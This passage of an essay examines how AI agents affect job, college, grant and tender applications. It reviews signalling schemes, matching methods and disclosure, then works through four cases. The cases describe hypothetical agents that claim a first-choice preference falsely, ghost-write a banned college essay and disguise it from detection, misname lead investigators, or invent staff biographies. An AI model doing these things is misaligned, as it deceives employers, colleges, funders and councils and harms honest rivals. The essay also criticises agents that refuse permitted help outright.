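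If an employer really does ignore cover letters, holding back also serves the applicant. A long tailored letter does nothing for the accountant, so an agent that cares only about her should send the short, true letter the form requires and put its effort into something the employer will look at.

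## Alternatives to mass tailoring, tried on four cases

An employer that no longer trusts tailored letters still needs to know whether an applicant wants the job and can do it. Applicants could show both in ways that work even when writing takes little effort. An employer or job platform must set up most of these, and an agent can then help its applicant use them well.

### Signals that an agent cannot multiply

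The accountant's agent can write "you are my first choice" to 300 employers. But if a job site gives her only one flag a month to mark a job she especially wants, she can't flag both a charity and a bank that month, and AI doesn't change that. If she flags the charity, it can infer that she is more interested in it than in most of the other places on her list.

A free flag also treats applicants more equally than a fee. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect platforms to respond to AI agents with charges or other limits. A charge of $2 per application would discourage careless ones, but 300 applications would cost $600, which is harder for someone out of work to pay. The platform has to stop people from opening ten accounts to get ten flags, and checking identities means applicants give up some privacy.

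Economists introduced such a scheme for their own job market in 2006. Each candidate can signal interest to up to two employers, and the American Economic Association (AEA) passes the signals on privately, according to its *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market*. The AEA advises candidates to choose departments they like that might doubt their chances of hiring them, even if these aren't their top two choices.

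Coles and colleagues found in 2010 that signalling a department was linked to a better chance of an interview there. But *Propose with a rose?* (Lee and Niederle, 2014) notes that the data came from a small group of candidates who chose to answer a survey. The data also lacked details about the candidates' quality and where else they had applied.

Lee and Niederle ran a cleaner test on a South Korean dating site in 2008. Each of the 613 participants could send a standard message asking for a date to up to ten people, and could attach a virtual rose to a request to show special interest. Most participants had two roses, but a randomly chosen fifth had eight. Recipients could accept up to ten requests.

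Attaching a rose to a date request raised its chance of acceptance by 3.3 percentage points, or about 20%, compared with a request without one from an equally desirable person. The increase was more than 50% when the site's index rated the sender as more desirable than the recipient, who might otherwise have doubted that the sender was serious. People randomly assigned eight roses also got more dates from their requests than people assigned two, and the random assignment means this can't be because keener daters sent more roses.

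Many participants used their roses badly. About a third of the men and more than two thirds of the women sent some requests without a rose while they still had roses left. About 30% of roses went to the most desirable recipients, who didn't respond to them. An agent could help here, for example by suggesting that the accountant flag the small charity that would otherwise assume she was out of its reach.

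### How many signals to give out

Signals lose their value if applicants have too many. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* analyses a simple market with equal numbers of applicants and employers. Suppose each applicant signals *k* employers, and each employer makes one offer, choosing at random among the people who signalled it. The share of applicants who get an offer is

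1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*, where *q* = (1 − exp(−*k*)) / *k*.

Here *q* is the chance that any one signal brings an offer. With one signal each, 63% of applicants get an offer, because some employers receive several signals and others none. The figure peaks at 68% with three signals. With 30 it falls to 64%, because nearly every employer has someone to choose but many choose the same people. If applicants can rank their three signals, the figure rises to 74%.

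In other models that the paper reviews, the best number of signals is between zero and four. In one of them, signals reduce the number of matches because nearly all applicants want the same employers and the few with different preferences cause confusion.

Medical residencies, the training posts for new doctors in the United States, have tried much larger numbers of signals. Before signals were introduced, applicants in orthopaedic surgery were sending more than 85 applications each, according to AOA's *Preference Signaling for Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* (2025). The specialty then gave each applicant 30 signals, while family medicine gives five. The table uses figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC, 2026), which runs the application service, to show what share of graduates of American MD-granting schools the median programme interviewed.

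| Specialty | With a signal | Without a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Orthopaedic surgery | 26% | 0% |
| Dermatology | 61% (gold), 14% (silver) | 0% |
| Psychiatry | 58% | 10% |
| Family medicine | 78% | 49% |
| Internal medicine and psychiatry combined | 40% | 45% |

These differences probably overstate the effect of a signal, because AAMC doesn't adjust for the other things programmes consider, and applicants presumably signal programmes where they have a chance. A signal also doesn't offset every disadvantage. In family medicine, the median programme interviewed 12% of foreign-trained applicants who signalled it, compared with 49% of American MD graduates who didn't.

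The Sheriff of Sodium's *ERAS 2024 Preliminary Data Drop* (2023) points out that when applicants have 30 signals, a programme learns more from a missing signal than from a sent one. An orthopaedics programme can safely ignore anyone who didn't signal it, so the signals work as a cap on applications. Something similar happened in ear, nose and throat surgery, which went from five signals to 25. By 2024, 95.5% of successful applicants had signalled the programme that took them, up from less than 40% in the first year of signalling, according to *Analyzing Otolaryngology Signaling Match Trends Between 2018-2024 With Other Surgical Specialties*.

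A cap can still reduce congestion. In diagnostic radiology, applications per applicant have fallen by 20% since 2023, to 59, as the number of signals has grown, according to the Association of Program Directors in Radiology (APDR). But the programme directors surveyed in *Inaugural year of preference signaling in IM subspecialty fellowships* didn't think signals had reduced their workload. The same article cites a finding that a quarter of programmes for blood and cancer specialists read only applications with a signal.

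Greenhouse has brought scarce signals to ordinary jobs with My Dream Job, a flag that each applicant can use once a month. Royle (2026), in *CEO of the top-rated hiring platform says the job market is so bad*, reports that applicants have used it nearly half a million times. Chait says applicants who use the flag get hired about five times as often as everyone else, but they probably suit the jobs they flag better than the average applicant. The flag shows only interest, so the employer still has to find out whether the accountant can do the job.

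### Fewer, better-matched applications

An agent can reduce congestion without any new scheme by telling its applicant which applications are worth sending. The residency system offers some evidence that applicants act on such information. Applications had already begun to fall when AAMC added interview rates with and without a signal to its Residency Explorer tool, but AAMC reports that they fell dramatically only after that. The number of signals was changing in the same years, so the tool may not have caused the whole drop.

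An accountant's agent has much less information, since few companies publish how many applicants they interview or what those applicants had in common. Employers could help by stating which requirements are firm and how many people have already applied. Developers could train agents to give honest estimates instead of encouragement, though a service that charges by the application has little reason to do so.

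### Evidence that someone can check

A recommendation from a former employer is useful even if AI wrote it, as long as the person who signs it stands by it. Kessler and Sara Heller of the University of Michigan gave randomly chosen young people short letters from their summer job supervisors. In his column for Knowledge at Wharton, Kessler reports that the letters raised their employment by 4.5% over the next year and their earnings by 4.9% over four years.

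The accountant's agent could draft such a letter for a busy former manager to correct and sign. This wouldn't help someone looking for a first job, or someone whose last manager held a grudge. If managers signed whatever agents sent them, recommendations would become less informative too.

Employers can also ask applicants to do a sample of the work. A take-home exercise has the same weakness as a letter, since an agent can reconcile a set of practice accounts for the applicant. The employer learns more if it supervises the exercise or has the applicant explain her answers afterwards.

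Work samples can take applicants a lot of time. If 60 people each spend four hours on an exercise for one job, they do 240 hours of unpaid work, and 59 of them get nothing for it. Limiting the exercise to a shortlist of five cuts this to 20 hours, which an employer could afford to pay for. Some employers don't even reply afterward. In a Greenhouse survey reported in Axios' *How Greenhouse is taking on job ghosting* (2024), 12% of candidates said an employer went silent after a homework assignment.

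Greenhouse's proposal to interview every applicant with AI would deter mass applications partly because interviews take time. At 20 minutes each, 300 interviews would take the accountant 100 hours, so she would have to choose which jobs to apply for. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment in which job seekers did better with an AI interviewer than with a human one. But 38% of US applicants say they have walked away from a job because it included an AI interview, according to Axios (2026). Some may have been careless applicants whom employers were glad to lose, and others good candidates with better offers. The interviews would also stop deterring mass applications if agents could do them for applicants, so employers would need to check who was answering.

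### Disclosing AI help

An employer that knew which letters came from agents could discount their polish and still learn something from the rest. In the Dutch study, recruiters rewarded students who had written unaided, but they didn't visibly penalise the others. Admissions officers, however, marked down essays they only suspected of being AI-written. An applicant therefore can't know in advance whether disclosing an agent's help will count against her.

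Employers also learn little from voluntary disclosure about the applicants who stay silent. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants use AI and half of those admit it. The 60 who say nothing include 40 who used AI and 20 who didn't. If the employer favours the silent group, it mostly rewards people who hid their AI use.

An employer can reduce this problem by asking every applicant the same specific question, such as whether AI corrected the text, drafted it or chose what to include, and by promising not to score the answer. Developers could also let an agent produce a record of what it did. The accountant could then prove that this agent only corrected her grammar, but not that she used no other agent.

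### Letting agents negotiate a match

Agents for applicants and employers could also exchange information directly, without letters. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that both sides could describe what they want in ordinary language. Their agents would use these descriptions to rank thousands of options, which people find too tiring to do themselves.

A matching method called deferred acceptance could then use the rankings. Each applicant's agent first applies to her top choice. Each employer provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of vacancies, and rejects the rest. Rejected applicants move on to their next choice, and an employer can drop someone it has kept for a new applicant it prefers. At the end, no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got.

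Applicants can't do better under this method by lying about their preferences, so the accountant would have no reason to tell every employer that it was her first choice. She could still gain by exaggerating her experience, because that would move her up the employers' rankings. The system would therefore also need verified qualifications and references.

Agents could also make it safer to ask sensitive questions. An applicant may avoid asking about maternity leave for fear of what the employer will infer. If both sides committed their agents to ask every legally permitted question and pass on only the relevant answers, asking would reveal nothing about her. This would be a pooling equilibrium, created deliberately to keep private something the employer should not infer.

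To represent the accountant well, however, an agent would have to know a great deal about her, perhaps including the lowest salary she would accept, her health and why she wants to leave her job. Shahidi and colleagues warn that agents can leak personal data and that companies can act on what they infer from it, for example by offering less to a woman they think is pregnant. A job site that supplied the agent might also steer her towards its own paying customers. An agent she brought herself would serve her interests better, but the site might restrict its access.

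Such an exchange would need platforms to set common rules and many employers to take part. It remains a proposal, and Shahidi and colleagues regard the overall effect of agents on welfare as an open empirical question.

### The accountant's 300 applications

An agent can respond to a request in three broad ways. It can do whatever most improves the applicant's chances (full optimisation), combine truthful tailoring with candid advice, or refuse.

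Suppose 40 of the accountant's 300 jobs closely match her experience and each gives her a 10% chance of an interview, while the other 260 each give her a 1% chance. For the table, suppose also that recruiters spend two minutes on each application.

| What happens | Expected interviews | Recruiters' time |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends all 300, each claiming to be for her first choice | 6.6 | 10 hours |
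| She takes the agent's advice and sends 40 truthful letters | 4 | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| The agent refuses and she writes 15 letters to close matches | 1.5 | 30 minutes |
| The agent refuses and she buys another tool | About 6.6 | 10 hours |

If she followed the advice, she would get 2.6 fewer interviews. A monthly flag would add back only 0.4, even if it raised her chance with one employer from 10% to 50%. To make up the difference without the flag, her average chance with the 40 close matches would have to rise to 16.5%. That might be possible if she used the time to collect references and meet people who work there, but a letter alone is unlikely to raise it that much.

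An applicant who already has a job might accept the shorter list, but one whose rent is due might reasonably want all 300 applications sent. A candid agent could send them and leave out any false claim that an employer is her first choice. She would lose little, since employers don't believe such claims anyway.

The shorter list saves recruiters almost nine hours and leaves more interviews for other applicants. But some employers miss a candidate they would have liked, because the 260 weaker matches would have led to two or three interviews. Refusing to help saves recruiters time only if the applicant doesn't switch to another tool.

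### The student whose college bans AI-written essays

The student from the shop is applying to a college that lets applicants use AI to correct grammar but not to write. An agent designed only to get her in might write the essay, roughen its style to avoid detection and leave her to sign that it was her own work. This would save her a few evenings, but she could lose her place if the college found out, and applicants in the earlier studies who used AI were no more likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't. It would also be unfair to applicants who obeyed the ban, and the college would learn less about how she writes.

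A candid agent would check the rule, correct her grammar and tell her that the rest of the essay has to be hers. It could still help her find suitable colleges and keep track of deadlines. It could also suggest that she ask a teacher to mention that she works every evening, which would give the college evidence from someone else.

The agent might also tell her about applying early. Lee and Niederle cite a 2003 study that found this could double an average applicant's chances at 14 selective colleges, though the researchers saw only part of what the colleges knew. Some early applications commit a student to enrol, which is risky if she needs to compare financial aid offers.

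If many of her rivals cheat successfully, she may lose a place by taking this honest approach. Her agent can't solve that problem, but the college could by asking for a supervised writing sample.

If an agent refused to help a college applicant at all, she would lose grammar corrections that the college allows, while richer applicants could still pay someone to check their grammar. The refusal would give the college and her rivals little that they were entitled to.

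### The researcher near a submission limit

The biologist has sent five applications to the NIH this year, one short of its limit, and has three more ideas. Her agent could draft all three proposals in a day and name colleagues as lead investigators on two of them, even though she would run the projects. Those two applications would misstate who was in charge, and the NIH could withdraw a grant if it found that AI had substantially developed the proposal. Each colleague would also use up one of their own six applications, and reviewers would have to write six more critiques.

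Suppose the ideas have a 20%, 12% and 8% chance of funding. Submitting all three would bring her 0.4 grants on average, and submitting only the best would bring 0.2. The limit therefore halves the number of grants she can expect, but with a fixed budget, any extra grant she won would otherwise have gone to another applicant.

Like a scarce signal, the limit also makes her choose, and she probably knows better than the reviewers which idea is most promising. A candid agent could look for flaws in each plan and check whether anyone has already done the work. She would write the proposal herself, and the agent would handle the administrative parts that the NIH allows it to do. She could save the second idea for next year or take it to another funder.

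If the agent refused even this help, she might have to spend several days on paperwork. Her competitors would benefit if she missed the deadline, but the public might lose the best of the three projects.

### The small firm that overstates its capacity

The owner of the payroll firm asks an agent to improve a tender that claims ten specialists, but the firm employs only six. In the earlier example, an honest tender scored 72.4 points and lost to the rival's 76, while one with an invented team scored 96.4. An agent acting only to win would keep the claim of ten specialists and perhaps add convincing biographies for the four who don't exist. The honest rival would lose the contract, the council would overpay, and the firm could later owe more in damages than it had earned.

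A candid agent would ask for a staff list, point out that the contract may hold the firm to its claim, and look for a real way to fill the gap. Suppose another payroll company agrees in writing to supply four specialists for £5,000. The firm's price rises from £110,000 to £115,000, which lowers its price score to 34.8. If evaluators now give it four out of five for quality, worth 48 points, it wins with 82.8.

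The council would pay £15,000 more than the rival's price, but the staff it paid for would exist. The rival would still lose, but to a bid that is better under the published criteria. If no partner is available before the deadline, the agent can only help the owner submit an honest bid that will probably lose, or suggest a smaller contract.

If the agent refused to work on the tender at all, the owner might submit the false version anyway, without hearing about the risk or the alternative. If he decided not to bid, the council wouldn't be misled but might lose a capable bidder for smaller jobs. Whichever tool the firm uses, the council can protect itself by asking every bidder for a staff list and checking the winner's before it signs.
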